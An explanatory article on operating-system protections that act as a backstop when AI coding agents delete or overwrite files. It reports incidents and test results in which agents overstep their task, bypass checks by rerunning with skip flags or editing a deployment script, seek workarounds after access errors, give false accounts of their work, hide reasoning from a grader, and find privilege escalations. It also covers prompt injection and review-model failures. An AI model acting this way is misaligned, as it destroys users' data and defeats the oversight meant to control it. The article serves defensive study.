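# Operating system protections for critical files as a backstop for AI agents

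## How a file is deleted, and who can refuse

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools and running commands, choosing each step based on the result of the last. Programmers use agents to fix bugs, install software and tidy directories, often on the disk that holds their own documents, passwords and unfinished work. Sometimes an agent deletes or overwrites a file that nobody asked it to touch. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files.

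Operating systems had defences against careless deletion long before agents existed. They can block the deletion of certain files, and they can keep older copies to restore. Many command-line tools can also preview what a command would do. Most of these defences work the same way whether a person or an agent issues the command, so they are candidates for a backstop, meaning a protection that still works after the model has decided on a harmful action. How much they help depends on where they act between the model's decision and the disk.

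### From the model's text to the disk

A language model produces text and cannot read or write to a disk itself. Some of that text is a request to use a tool, and the program around the model that executes these requests is called the harness. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

A harness usually gives the model access to files through built-in tools for reading, searching and editing, and through a shell tool, which passes a line of text (a shell command) to the operating system's command interpreter. The University of Vermont warns in its guidance that a control on one route does not automatically cover the other. Zhong and colleagues list no delete tool among Claude Code's built-in file tools, so Claude Code normally deletes files through the shell.

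Suppose a user, Ana, asks an agent to clear out old build files, and the model writes `rm -r ~/shop/build/*`. `rm` is the standard Unix program for removing files, `-r` makes it descend into subdirectories, `~` stands for Ana's home directory, and `*` stands for the contents of the `build` directory.

The harness may first compare this text with a list of rules. Claude Code checks the rules that deny a command first, then those that ask the user for approval, then those that allow it, and applies the first match. It splits chained commands into their parts and strips wrappers such as `timeout`, but it still matches only text. According to Anthropic's documentation, a rule against commands that begin with `git push` does not match `git -C . push`, and such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". A rule against `rm` also doesn't catch a Python script that removes the same files.

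The text check also happens before the shell works out which files the command will affect. Bash, a widely used shell, does this in the fixed order described in GNU's *3.5 Shell Expansions*. It replaces `~` with `/home/ana`, fills in any variables, and then replaces the `*` with a sorted list of matching filenames. By default, the list leaves out names that begin with a dot, as GNU's *3.5.8 Filename Expansion* explains. When `rm` starts, it receives only the finished list, which doesn't show whether the files were named one by one or matched by a pattern.

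A small error at this step can do enormous damage. If the model had written `"$DIR"/*` while `DIR` was empty, the shell would have produced `/*`, meaning everything at the top of the filesystem. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent tried to delete a file named `~`. It did not escape the character, so the shell expanded it and the agent deleted the user's home directory.

Next, `rm` calls the kernel, the core of the operating system, to remove each file. On Linux it uses the system call `unlink` or its variant `unlinkat`. The kernel reads the path from left to right and checks for search permission on every directory along it. It also follows symbolic links, which are entries that point to another path, up to a limit of 40 according to the Linux manual's *path_resolution(7)*. If `build` is a link to a directory on an external drive, the kernel removes the files from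 that drive.

The kernel then checks permissions. Deleting a file requires write access to the directory that contains it, not to the file itself, because a deletion changes the directory's list of names. Ana can set her thesis to read-only and the kernel will still let her delete it. The Linux manual's *unlink(2)* lists several other grounds for refusal, including an immutable mark on the file and a filesystem mounted read-only.

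If nothing blocks the deletion, the filesystem removes the file's name. If the file has no other names and no running program has it open, its space becomes available for reuse. There is no trash folder or confirmation prompt at this level.

Overwriting a file destroys its contents without deleting the file itself. A command such as `echo done > notes.txt` makes the shell open the file and empty it before writing, without calling `unlink`, so a guard that monitors only deletions misses it. Overwriting requires write permission on the file, so the read-only setting that failed to protect the thesis from deletion does protect it from being overwritten, at least until someone changes the setting back.

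### Why ordinary permissions rarely help

Unix permissions separate users from one another. Each file has three sets of permissions, for its owner, for a group and for everyone else, and the kernel applies the set that matches the user identity of the program making the request. A program normally inherits that identity from whatever started it. If Ana starts the harness, the harness runs as Ana, and so do the shell and `rm`, so the kernel cannot distinguish her agent's deletions from her own. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the result: "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

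Permissions still protect what Ana could not delete herself, such as other people's files and most of the operating system. On a shared directory, a setting called the sticky bit lets an unprivileged user delete a file only if they own the file or the directory. On a personal laptop, though, permissions mainly protect the operating system, which Ana can reinstall in an afternoon. Her photographs and uncommitted code are harder to replace, but the agent can delete them because it has her permissions.

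Root, the administrator account on Unix systems, bypasses permission checks on files. An agent that runs as root, or that can use `sudo` (a command that runs another command with administrator rights) without a password, can therefore delete system files as easily as Ana's. As a partial safeguard, Claude Code on Linux and macOS refuses to start as root in the mode that skips permission prompts, unless it detects a recognised sandbox (a restriction that the operating system enforces on what a process can reach).

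The Linux manual exempts privileged processes from the sticky bit, but lists no exemption for an immutable file or a read-only filesystem. Root has to lift those protections in a separate step before deleting the file, and an accidental deletion is unlikely to include that step.

### Prevent, preview, undo

A protection can act before, during or after the harmful command. It can prevent the operation by refusing it, as the kernel does with an immutable file. It can preview the command by showing what it would do while there is still time to stop it. It can undo the command by restoring the earlier state from a copy. Zhong and colleagues divide filesystem protections similarly, into "gate", "introspect" and "undo", although their inspection step happens after a command has run and before its changes become final.

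Prevention, preview and undo have different drawbacks. Prevention requires someone to decide beforehand which files matter, and it gets in the way whenever the agent has a good reason to change one. A preview helps only if someone reads it carefully. Undo lets the agent work freely, but it needs a copy that was made before the damage and survived it. Restoring a copy also can't take back a secret that the agent has already read and sent elsewhere.

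Which job is most useful also depends on how the harmful command came about. Three sources matter here.

A slip is a command whose effect differs from what the model intended, for example because of bad quoting, the wrong directory, or a folder that turns out to be shared. The unescaped `~` was a slip. A preview works well against slips because even the model that wrote the command can notice that the list of files is unexpected.

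An over-broad reading of the task is harder to catch, because the command does exactly what the model intended. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an overeager action as one that the user did not authorise, explicitly or implicitly, and that either changes something or reads sensitive data. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to tidy a directory of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth, `.env.old`, is the only copy of the credentials for a production system. Three of the four agents shown deleted the credentials. Showing the model a preview would probably not have helped, because the model would have expected to see `.env.old` on the list, but a person might have caught the mistake.

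The third source is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page, a project file or a tool's output and the model follows them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adds a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. The two cases are much alike for a filesystem, because in both the commands may be deliberate and the agent may respond to a refusal by looking for a way around it. Prevention and undo therefore help only if the agent cannot tamper with them.

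### What "independent of the model's judgment" requires

Teaching slides from UT Austin describe the boundary around an agent as limits that "hold even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing". To meet that standard, a protection must satisfy three conditions.

The first is that the operating system's check does not rely on a model's judgment, as many harness checks now do. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic has made this the default mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code. When Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real overeager actions, the classifier let 17% of them through. That is far better than no check, but the protection still depends on a model judging the situation correctly. Asking a person avoids this problem in theory, but Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of permission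 prompts.

Second, the model must not be able to switch the protection off. The agent has the user's rights, so it can disable anything Ana can disable with a plain command. Git, for example, keeps a project's history in an ordinary directory, `.git`, and Zhong and colleagues point out that an agent can delete or overwrite it. The protection therefore has to depend on something the agent lacks, such as an administrator password, a different user account or access to another machine.

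A protection with an easy override still guards against accidents, but an agent intent on finishing its task might look for the override. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with a flag that skipped the check.

The third condition is that no single mistake defeats both the model and the protection. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the auto mode classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly took something the user had said as consent to the action. If an agent interprets "clean up the PR" too broadly, the classifier reviewing it may do the same. Similarly, one deletion can destroy both the data and its backup if they are stored together. Qu and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which an agent in Cursor, another coding tool, erased the production database of a company called PocketOS along with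 its backup, which was on the same volume.

### Coverage and strictness

An example with invented numbers shows how much these conditions help. Suppose an agent runs 500 commands a day, and one command in 10,000 is a harmful slip. Without protection, there is one harmful slip every 20 days on average.

A guard's coverage is the share of slips that reach it, and its strictness is the share of those that it stops. It therefore stops a fraction of all slips equal to its coverage times its strictness, and the rest cause damage.

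| Coverage | Strictness | One harmful slip gets through every |
|---|---|---|
| no guard | no guard | 20 days |
| 100% | 95% | 400 days |
| 50% | 95% | about 38 days |
| 50% | 100% | 40 days |
| 90% | 95% | about 138 days |

A guard that stops 95% of the slips it covers loses most of its benefit if half of all slips take a route it does not cover, such as a Python script when the guard checks only `rm`. Making the guard stop every slip it covers would then gain two days, while extending it to cover 90% of all slips, and still stopping 95% of those, would gain a hundred days.

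The formula treats coverage and strictness alike, so a guard that covered everything but stopped only half would be just as poor. Coverage matters more in practice because the kernel's refusals are close to absolute where they apply, which leaves most of the room for improvement in coverage. Undo also has limited coverage. Claude Code saves copies of files before it edits them, but according to Anthropic's glossary, rewinding does not reverse a shell command's changes to a file unless the agent had already used its editing tools on that file. There might be no copy at all of the files in Ana's `build` directory.

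How much a second guard helps depends on which deletions it covers and whether it fails for the same reasons as the first. Suppose an agent attempts a deletion that should be blocked once every 20 days, and each guard stops 95% of the attempts it covers. If both guards cover every attempt and fail for unrelated reasons, one deletion gets through every 8,000 days, or about 22 years. If each guard covers only half the attempts, one gets through about every 400 days when they cover different halves. When they cover the same half, one gets through about every 40 days, which is barely better than one guard alone.

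These calculations assume that an agent stops trying to delete a file once a command is blocked. That is often true when the command was a slip, but less often when the agent treats the deletion as part of its job. In some of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the harness blocked deletion through a built-in tool and the agent used `rm` instead. An agent that keeps trying other forms of a command will eventually try one that the guard does not cover, which moves the interval back towards 20 days.

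## What damage reports and laboratory tests show

The rate of one harmful slip in 10,000 commands was an assumption. Public reports can't supply the real rate, because nobody files a report when a command goes well, but they show what agents destroy and how. The AI companies' tests produce rates, but mostly for situations that the companies deliberately made difficult.

### 290 public reports

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 were issues on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. Another 31 came from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue of security flaws. The researchers left out duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action. The reports cover 13 harnesses, with the most about Claude Code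 (97) and Codex (61).

The researchers classed 158 of the 290 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits, in which someone demonstrated an attack, and 83 as weaknesses, meaning flaws with no demonstrated harm. They first labelled 100 reports by hand and wrote definitions. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers compared its labels with their own on the first 100, reviewed its output by hand and refined the definitions as they went.

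The impact figures come from the 207 incidents and exploits, and each excludes cases where the answer was unknown. Overwriting was the most common harm, at 44%, followed by deletion at 39% and leaked secrets at 17%. A guard that checks only for deletions would therefore miss more than half of the cases. Some agents replaced working source code with placeholders, and others emptied files or replaced real data with generated data.

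In 42% of cases, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on, to system files (15%), the user's other files (14%) or secrets (13%). One agent, trying to fix a missing header file, removed all the tools for building the program.

After causing damage, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases, recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account, such as invented test results, in 11%. An undo system that relies on the agent to request a restore would therefore help little in most of these cases. Users permanently lost data in 40% of cases, including 23% in which they lost all the affected data and 17% in which they lost part of it. They easily reversed the damage in another 31%, for example with a Git command, and recovered the data with considerable effort in the remaining 29%.

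These percentages describe complaints, and people complain about losses that are large, strange or infuriating. Someone who restores a file in ten seconds rarely writes about it, so the 40% is probably too high for agent damage in general. Unnoticed damage is probably underrepresented, because users can't report harm they never notice. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of cases, and the 8% of cases in which the victim stayed unaware came from security researchers. Claude Code had 97 reports and Cursor had 37, but this doesn't show that Claude Code is more dangerous, since the counts also depend on how many people use each harness and where they complain.

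### What went wrong

Zhong and colleagues traced causes to the model in 168 reports, the harness in 218 and the user in 105, with many reports counted more than once. These counts include the 83 weaknesses, which probably involve a harness more often than a model, so the harness's higher count doesn't mean that it causes more of the damage.

In 50 reports, the model understood the task but extended its scope. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all of the project's code. In another 76, the model pursued the wrong goal, such as deleting files that the user wanted to archive. Only 27 reports involve incorrect use of a tool, which is the category closest to a slip. In one of them, a command with faulty quoting wiped an entire drive. Since previews work best against slips, previews alone would probably not prevent most of the model's errors.

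Explicit instructions helped less than users might expect. In 38 reports the model ignored an instruction, and one agent later explained that it tends to "skip the step of checking the rules". (A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, but the rule had certainly failed.)

In 28 reports, the instruction had dropped out of the model's working context. When a session grows long, the harness condenses the earlier conversation into a summary, which may omit a rule that Ana typed in the first minute. A better model can't follow a rule it no longer has, but the harness can help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for its September 2026 model, describes an experimental Codex feature that lets the model keep notes and search earlier parts of the session.

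Command filters, which match only text, were a factor in 52 reports. A filter that blocks `rm` can miss `unlink`, `find -delete` and many other commands that delete files. A single permitted command can also do many things, depending on its arguments. Attackers have used the arguments of commands on a harness's allowed list to write files and run code of their choice.

Fixed policies, a factor in 130 reports, fail by being too permissive or too strict. Some harnesses let an agent write anywhere in the project by default, and agents have overwritten credential files as a result. Stricter settings interfere with work, so people turn them off. One Cursor user disabled delete protection to let the agent clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

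The user's approval is the last safeguard, but users tire of giving it. In 80 reports, the agent ran with automatic approval, which users often choose to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Users who do read the prompts may learn little from them. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace a word in a file. Codex displayed a dense script and offered not to ask again about `sed -i`, a command that can rewrite any text file the user can edit.

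These failures make one another more likely. A strict rule interrupts the work, the user switches it off, and no protection is left when the model makes a mistake. A backstop that rarely interferes is therefore more likely to still be on when that happens. Zhong and colleagues built their own filesystem, YoloFS, partly for this reason.

### OpenAI's tests of accidental destruction

In early 2026, OpenAI began training and testing its Codex models to avoid reverting edits that a user makes while the model works. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered such edits. In training, a simulated user made conflicting edits while GPT-5.3-Codex worked, and the model earned a reward if it did not revert them. OpenAI also used the harness to instruct the model to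 raise such conflicts with the user before continuing.

A new test then measured whether models preserved the user's edits and avoided destructive actions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives four models' scores on this test and two measures from a harder one, in which the model had to undo its own changes after a long session and leave the user's alone. Higher scores are better.

| Model | Avoids destructive actions | Reverts its own work perfectly | Preserves the user's work |
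|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex did much better than its predecessor on the first measure and worse on the other two, so training against one form of data loss did not carry over to a closely related one. GPT-5.5 improved on all three but scored only 0.57 for preserving the user's work. Results should be better in ordinary sessions, because the tests make the user's edits an obstacle to the model's task.

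OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites. The two models tied on a measure that combines avoiding overwrites with finishing the task. The comparison slightly favors GPT-5.5, because OpenAI had tested earlier models with extra cautionary instructions and trained GPT-5.6 to work without them.

OpenAI also replayed past internal coding sessions. It removed the last turn of each conversation, had Sol produce a new one while a simulator supplied the results of its tool calls, and used another model to grade the behaviour from 0 to 4. Grade 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. Sol took grade 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, though OpenAI describes the absolute rate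 as low. OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence was partly responsible, and advises users to supervise its coding work, particularly over long sessions.

In one example of that persistence, from real use at OpenAI, a user authorised Sol to delete three named virtual machines (simulated computers that run on shared hardware). Sol couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose three other machines without asking, killed their running processes and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one of them might be lost. A filter that allowed deletion commands because the user had authorised deletion would not have stopped this, but limiting Sol's access rights to the three named machines would have.

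### The improvement in GPT-6 Astra

Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did far better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests that placed models in realistic workplace applications such as email, messaging and project management. The tasks had ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but every one could be done safely.

The launch post also includes results from an internal computer-use safety benchmark. In a later post for business customers, *GPT‑6 Astra*, OpenAI said the benchmark's scenarios include exposed confidential information, dashboards shared too broadly and deleted data. The figures below are failure rates.

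| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace tasks: destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| The same, with confirmation policy | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Workplace tasks: any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Computer-use safety benchmark | 22.0% | 2.4% |
| The same, with automated review | 4.3% | 1.8% |

The confirmation policy is a paragraph of instructions on when the model should stop and ask the user. It reduced Sol's destructive actions to 0.0%, so on this narrow measure it did as well as a new model. The policy still depends on the model recognising when to ask.

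Automated review, in which a second model checks proposed actions, removed about four fifths of Sol's failures on the benchmark but only a quarter of Astra's. One plausible reason is that the mistakes a strong model still makes are also hard for another model to spot. If so, model review adds less protection as both models improve, which is an argument for a different kind of check.

The gain was smaller in the replayed coding sessions. Across 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags at grade 3 or above and Sol received 73. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of sessions, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded such sessions, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol.

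The grading model also relied on the tested model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found Astra less likely to put incriminating information there. Flags might therefore have fallen partly because misbehaviour was harder to see. This should matter less for deletions, since OpenAI's tests indicate that highly destructive actions are recognisable without the reasoning.

OpenAI tested what models did after meeting a barrier such as an access-denied error. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol looked for another way to do the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The stakes were mostly low, but even Astra's rate is high for any protection that blocks only the obvious route.

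In one of the replayed sessions, a user asked Astra to deploy emergency changes from an unreviewed branch, but the deployment script accepted only the main branch. Astra edited the script to allow an exception and then attempted the deployment. Because the agent could edit the script, the safeguard worked only as long as the agent left the script unchanged.

### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, has a section on destructive or reckless actions in pursuit of a user's goals. One test, described in the web summary *Claude Code*, started from real Claude Code sessions in which a model had deleted files, forced Git operations or killed jobs without permission. Anthropic cut each session off just before the destructive step and had Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview each continue from there. In sessions where Opus 4.6 had originally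 acted destructively, it did so again about 40% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so about 15% of the time.

These rates apply only to situations that had already led to damage once, so rates in ordinary use would be far lower. The 40% rate also means that the same model in the same position did something harmless more often than not, so a single clean trial of a risky task is weak evidence that the next attempt will be safe.

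Later Anthropic models have not improved steadily. Anthropic reported that reckless and destructive actions were "substantially reduced" in Opus 4.8. It ranked the newer Mythos 5 roughly level with Opus 4.8 on overall alignment and slightly behind Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 still sometimes acted destructively to reach a user's goal, and analysis of its internal workings indicated that it was aware at the time that the actions were transgressive. A warning would add little in such cases, because the model already registers that the action is transgressive.

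On OpenAI's computer-use benchmark, Claude Opus 5 failed in 11.5% of cases, Claude Fable 5.1 in 9.5%, and Astra in 2.4%. OpenAI ran all three in a simplified research harness without the usual extra protections, so the ranking may not hold in the products people use.

### Do better models make a backstop unnecessary?

The case for relying on the model is better than it was a year ago. Zhong and colleagues' reports stop in March 2026, before GPT-5.5 and later models came out, and Astra's measured rate of destructive actions in workplace tasks is 0.0%. OpenAI describes the monitoring around Astra in *Path to Astra* (2026) and writes that it wants future models "aligned well enough that these safeguards are never triggered". If that happens, a protection that also blocks legitimate work will mostly be a nuisance.

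The amount of damage depends on the number of tasks as well as the error rate. Astra had 34 flags, or one in about 1,600 tasks, and Sol had 73, or one in about 740. Someone who gives an agent 20 tasks a day would see a flagged action about every 80 days with Astra and every 37 days with Sol. An office of 500 such people using Astra would see about six a day. These numbers only indicate the scale, because not every flag involves file damage and OpenAI's staff are not typical users.

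At those rates, a little more than doubling the workload would cancel Astra's advantage, and nine times as many tasks would cancel the ninefold improvement on the computer-use benchmark. Workloads are likely to grow, partly because the models are better. OpenAI reports that Astra and an updated harness complete computer-use tasks 1.9 times as fast as before, and in late September it launched "dots", agents that run continuously on their own cloud computers.

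People also watch a trusted agent less closely. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, another web summary of Anthropic's findings, lists this among the reasons why Mythos Preview could be both the company's best-aligned model at the time and its riskiest, and adds that a more capable model does more harm when it acts badly.

If a model passes *n* independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the 95% confidence level. After a thousand such trials, for example, the rate could still be as high as about one failure in every 333 tasks.

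Results also depend on the test. In one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, the company planted a forbidden target, and Astra never attacked it. When the UK AI Security Institute simulated difficult cybersecurity tasks, Astra attacked outside systems in 60 of 499 runs. That fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so it could behave differently towards real systems.

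The published scores also leave out much of what the damage reports describe. A failure rate counts losing a temporary file the same as losing the only copy of a thesis. The workplace tests took place in applications, so they provide little evidence about quoting errors in a shell. Testing the model alone also can't reveal a gap in the harness or a user who has stopped reading prompts.

Prompt injections also remain a problem. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 of them, some of which aimed to destroy data. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for Sol.

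More capable agents could also weaken the backstop. In expert-led tests, Astra found several previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to go from an ordinary user account to root. An agent that did this on Ana's laptop could remove protections that depend on its not having administrator rights. The danger is remote in everyday file tidying, where the agent has no reason to attack the system, but it is a reason to keep at least one copy of important data where the agent's machine can't alter it.

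Better models change which protections are worth their cost. Suppose a guard costs $50 a year in disk space and lost time, and prevents $1,000 of expected losses with an older model. If a new model is nine times safer and the workload stays the same, the guard prevents about $110 of losses and still pays for itself. A prompt before every command might cost $500 a year in attention, which would have been worthwhile with the old model but not with the new one.

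## Commands that refuse: rm and package managers

Some commands have built-in checks that stop them when a request matches a known disaster. These checks can cause almost no inconvenience because they interrupt only requests that hardly anyone makes on purpose, but that also limits how much they cover.

### Why rm refuses to delete the root directory

The best-known case is `rm`, which refuses to delete `/`, the root directory that contains everything else on a Unix system. The refusal began at Sun Microsystems, which made the Unix system Solaris. In *Slash is Safe*, Beck (2004) recalls that one of Sun's engineers asked "why don't we fix rm?" on a Friday afternoon when they were swapping horror stories about `rm -rf /`, in which `-f` makes `rm` delete without asking.

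Beck found the code trivial to change, but POSIX, the standard for how Unix commands behave, let `rm` reject only `.` and `..`, the names for the current directory and its parent. In March 2003 Beck asked the standards committee for an exception. The request, quoted in the question-and-answer page *Since when do the POSIX and GNU rm not delete /*, gives the example of a script containing `rm -rf $VARIABLE1/$VARIABLE2`. If neither variable has a value, the command becomes `rm -rf /`, which nobody could plausibly want to run.

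Some committee members thought `/` deserved no special treatment. Sun persuaded them with a technicality, pointing out that deleting `/` recursively eventually means trying to delete `.` and `..`, which the standard already allowed `rm` to refuse. The 2008 edition included the exception.

GNU's coreutils package, which supplies `rm` on most Linux systems, gained the check against deleting the root directory in December 2003, but release notes hosted by FreeBSD show that it was off by default. Users had to add `--preserve-root` to get it, and those careful enough to do so were unlikely to delete the root directory by mistake. GNU made it the default in September 2006. In an Ubuntu bug report about the old behaviour, *rm does not preserve root by default*, one user wrote that "sometimes more typing is a good thing" in defence of requiring an extra flag to delete everything.

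GNU's `rm` checks whether a path leads to `/` by comparing two numbers, one for the device that holds the directory and an inode number, which identifies the directory within its filesystem. Comparing the text of the path would be unreliable, because `/`, `//` and a symbolic link can all lead to the same directory. Ubuntu's security notice *CVE-2026-35349* (2026) describes this flaw in the `rm` from uutils, a rewrite of coreutils in the programming language Rust. That version compared the text, so a symbolic link to `/` could get past the check.

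A related flaw is more likely to affect an agent. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-35363* (2026), the Rust `rm` refused `.` but not `./`, so `rm -rf ./` deleted everything in the current directory and then printed "Invalid input". An agent that read this error could easily conclude that nothing had been deleted. *uutils coreutils CVEs* (Funk, 2026) reports that an audit of uutils found 113 issues, some of which led Ubuntu to keep GNU's `rm` in version 26.04. Ubuntu lists the uutils package in its 25.10 release as vulnerable to both flaws, so a harness that relies on this check should verify which `rm` the machine has.

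The option `--no-preserve-root` overrides `rm`'s refusal to delete `/`. `rm` accepted shortened forms, even `--n`, until a patch by Brady (2016) required the full spelling so that nobody could trick a user into typing the short one. The patch's test file also checks that, given `rm -r file1 / file2`, `rm` refuses `/`, reports a failure and still deletes both files. This follows the POSIX wording, quoted in the bug comment *Could people have a look at standards instead of trolling?*, that `rm` shall "do nothing more with such operands".

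`chmod` and `chown`, which change permissions and ownership, have weaker defaults than `rm`. GNU's *Treating / specially* explains that they will still run recursively from `/` through the whole system unless the user adds `--preserve-root`. GNU considers them arguably more dangerous than `rm` in this case because they run faster and so damage more files before anyone can interrupt them.

### Home directories and lists of folders

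When NetBSD's developers discussed copying Sun's change, Soda (2004), in *Re: forbidding rm -rf /*, asked what would happen if someone typed `rm -rf *` in the root directory. The check does nothing in that case, because `rm` receives only the expanded list, such as `bin boot etc home`, and none of those is the root directory, even though together they hold nearly everything on the machine.

The same applies to `rm -rf ~`, because `/home/ana` isn't the root directory either.

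*Since when do the POSIX and GNU rm not delete /* lists several other mistakes with the same result, including a misspelled variable, as in `"$diretcory"/*`, which the shell expands to `/*`, and a variable whose value ends in a stray space, which splits one path into two. Bash's `set -u` setting stops a command that uses a variable that doesn't exist. A harness could turn this on for every command, which would catch the misspelling but not the stray space or a variable that exists but is empty.

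Sun could make its rule nearly absolute because deleting `/` has no sensible use. Deleting a home directory sometimes does, for example when an administrator clears out a former employee's account. That is a reasonable argument against making every copy of `rm` refuse to do it. The argument is weak when an agent is running the command, because an agent almost never has a good reason to delete the home directory of the person it works for.

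### The Claude Code deletions of October to December 2025

Three incidents in late 2025 show the gap in practice. Docker has retold all three, though it sells sandboxes for agents and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

On 21 October, a developer reported that Claude Code had run `rm -rf` starting from the root of an Ubuntu system. The log contained thousands of "Permission denied" messages for system folders such as `/bin`, `/boot` and `/etc`, but every file the user owned was gone. GNU's `rm` would have refused a plain `rm -rf /` immediately, so the shell had probably expanded a pattern such as `/*`. The developer had not turned off Claude Code's permission prompts. According to Docker, the harness failed to detect what the command would expand to before the user approved it.

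The second report, on 28 November, involved a folder named `~`. Only the shell interprets `~` as the home directory. If a program receives the path `~/notes` directly, or if the path is in quotation marks, `~` is an ordinary name, and the program may create a folder called that. Claude Code had created one by mistake and later tried to remove it with an unquoted `rm -rf ~`, which deleted the user's home directory instead. The command `rm -rf ./~` would have removed the right folder.

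This mistake is hard to notice because the plan was sensible. Listing the project's files first would have shown a folder named `~`, consistent with the plan. The mistake would have been visible only in the expanded command.

The third incident became public on 8 December. A user had asked Claude Code to clean up packages in an old repository, according to a copy of the user's post, *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*. The agent ran this command:

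`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The first three items are project folders and the fourth is the home directory. The user lost documents, application data and the Keychain, where macOS stores passwords. Claude Code's login details were also in the home directory, so it could no longer connect to Anthropic. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's diagnosis from the log, that the agent had "accidentally included" the home directory. The diagnosis doesn't explain why the model added it, and nobody seems to know.

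Reading the command before approving it might not have helped. Walker, a developer, wrote that the first half of the command looks fine, and that the approval step would not have protected anyone who had already approved `rm` for the session.

Agents other than Claude Code have made the same error. A Cursor user reported losing files to `rm -rf ~` on 13 August 2025, in fegome90-cmd's *Cursor AI Executes Destructive Command (‘rm -rf ~’) During Development Session*, and Codex deleted home directories through the variable `$HOME` in July 2026. In the terms used earlier, the root check is very strict but covers almost nothing, and it offered no protection in any of the 2025 cases.

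Developers have tried to add protections themselves. In the Hacker News discussion *Claude CLI deleted my home directory and wiped my Mac*, one commenter described a hook (a script that the harness runs before each tool call) that blocks every `rm -rf`. Others had replaced `rm` with a shell function that moves files to the trash. Another commenter asked whether the hook also blocked deletion through Python or C, which command filters often miss.

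A hook receives the command's text before the shell expands it, while a replacement for `rm` receives the expanded list of paths. A harness could put its own version of `rm` ahead of the system's in the shell's search path. This version would compare each path's device and inode numbers with those of the home directory and the folders directly under `/`, and refuse the whole command if any matched.

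This would have stopped the November and December commands, and probably the October one. It would not stop `rm -rf ~/*`, which expands to the contents of the home directory, unless the harness also protected folders such as `Documents`. An agent could get around it by calling `/bin/rm`, but an agent that has simply made a mistake has no reason to try.

### Package managers check the outcome

A package manager installs, upgrades and removes software, and tracks which packages depend on which others. It usually runs with administrator rights, so ordinary permissions don't limit the damage it can do. Unlike `rm`, it works out every addition and removal before it changes anything, so it can check the outcome of a command even when the command looks harmless.

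Debian, the Linux distribution on which Ubuntu is based, marks some packages as essential. These include basic programs, such as a shell and coreutils, that the system needs even to repair itself. Debian's low-level package tool, `dpkg`, refuses to remove them without a special flag. For a long time, `apt`, the tool most people use, instead printed a warning and prompted the user to type "Yes, do as I say!"

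In November 2021, Linus Sebastian of the YouTube channel Linus Tech Tips published a video of his attempt to install the games platform Steam on Pop!_OS, an Ubuntu-based distribution. Because of a packaging error, `apt` could install Steam only by removing the desktop. It listed the packages it would remove, warned that this was potentially harmful and required him to type a confirmation phrase. Sebastian typed it, and `apt` removed the graphical desktop.

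The check had correctly detected the danger and displayed a warning to Sebastian, who had years of experience with computers. But he had asked to install a program, and he apparently saw typing the phrase as one more step towards that. In response, `apt`'s developers stopped it from proposing to remove essential packages to install something else. Current versions also refuse outright to remove essential packages unless the command includes `--allow-remove-essential`.

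Fedora's package manager, `dnf`, keeps a list of protected packages, including `dnf` itself, and also protects the running kernel. If an operation would remove any of them, even as a side effect, `dnf` reports an error and stops. An administrator can still empty the list for a single command with `--setopt=protected_packages=`, or avoid the check by using the lower-level tool `rpm`.

Python's installer, `pip`, poses a different danger. Linux distributions write some of their own tools in Python, and `sudo pip install` could overwrite a library that those tools need with an incompatible version. A Python standard called PEP 668 lets a distribution place a file named `EXTERNALLY-MANAGED` beside Python's standard library. When `pip` finds this file, it refuses to install anything outside a virtual environment, which is a separate folder of packages for one project.

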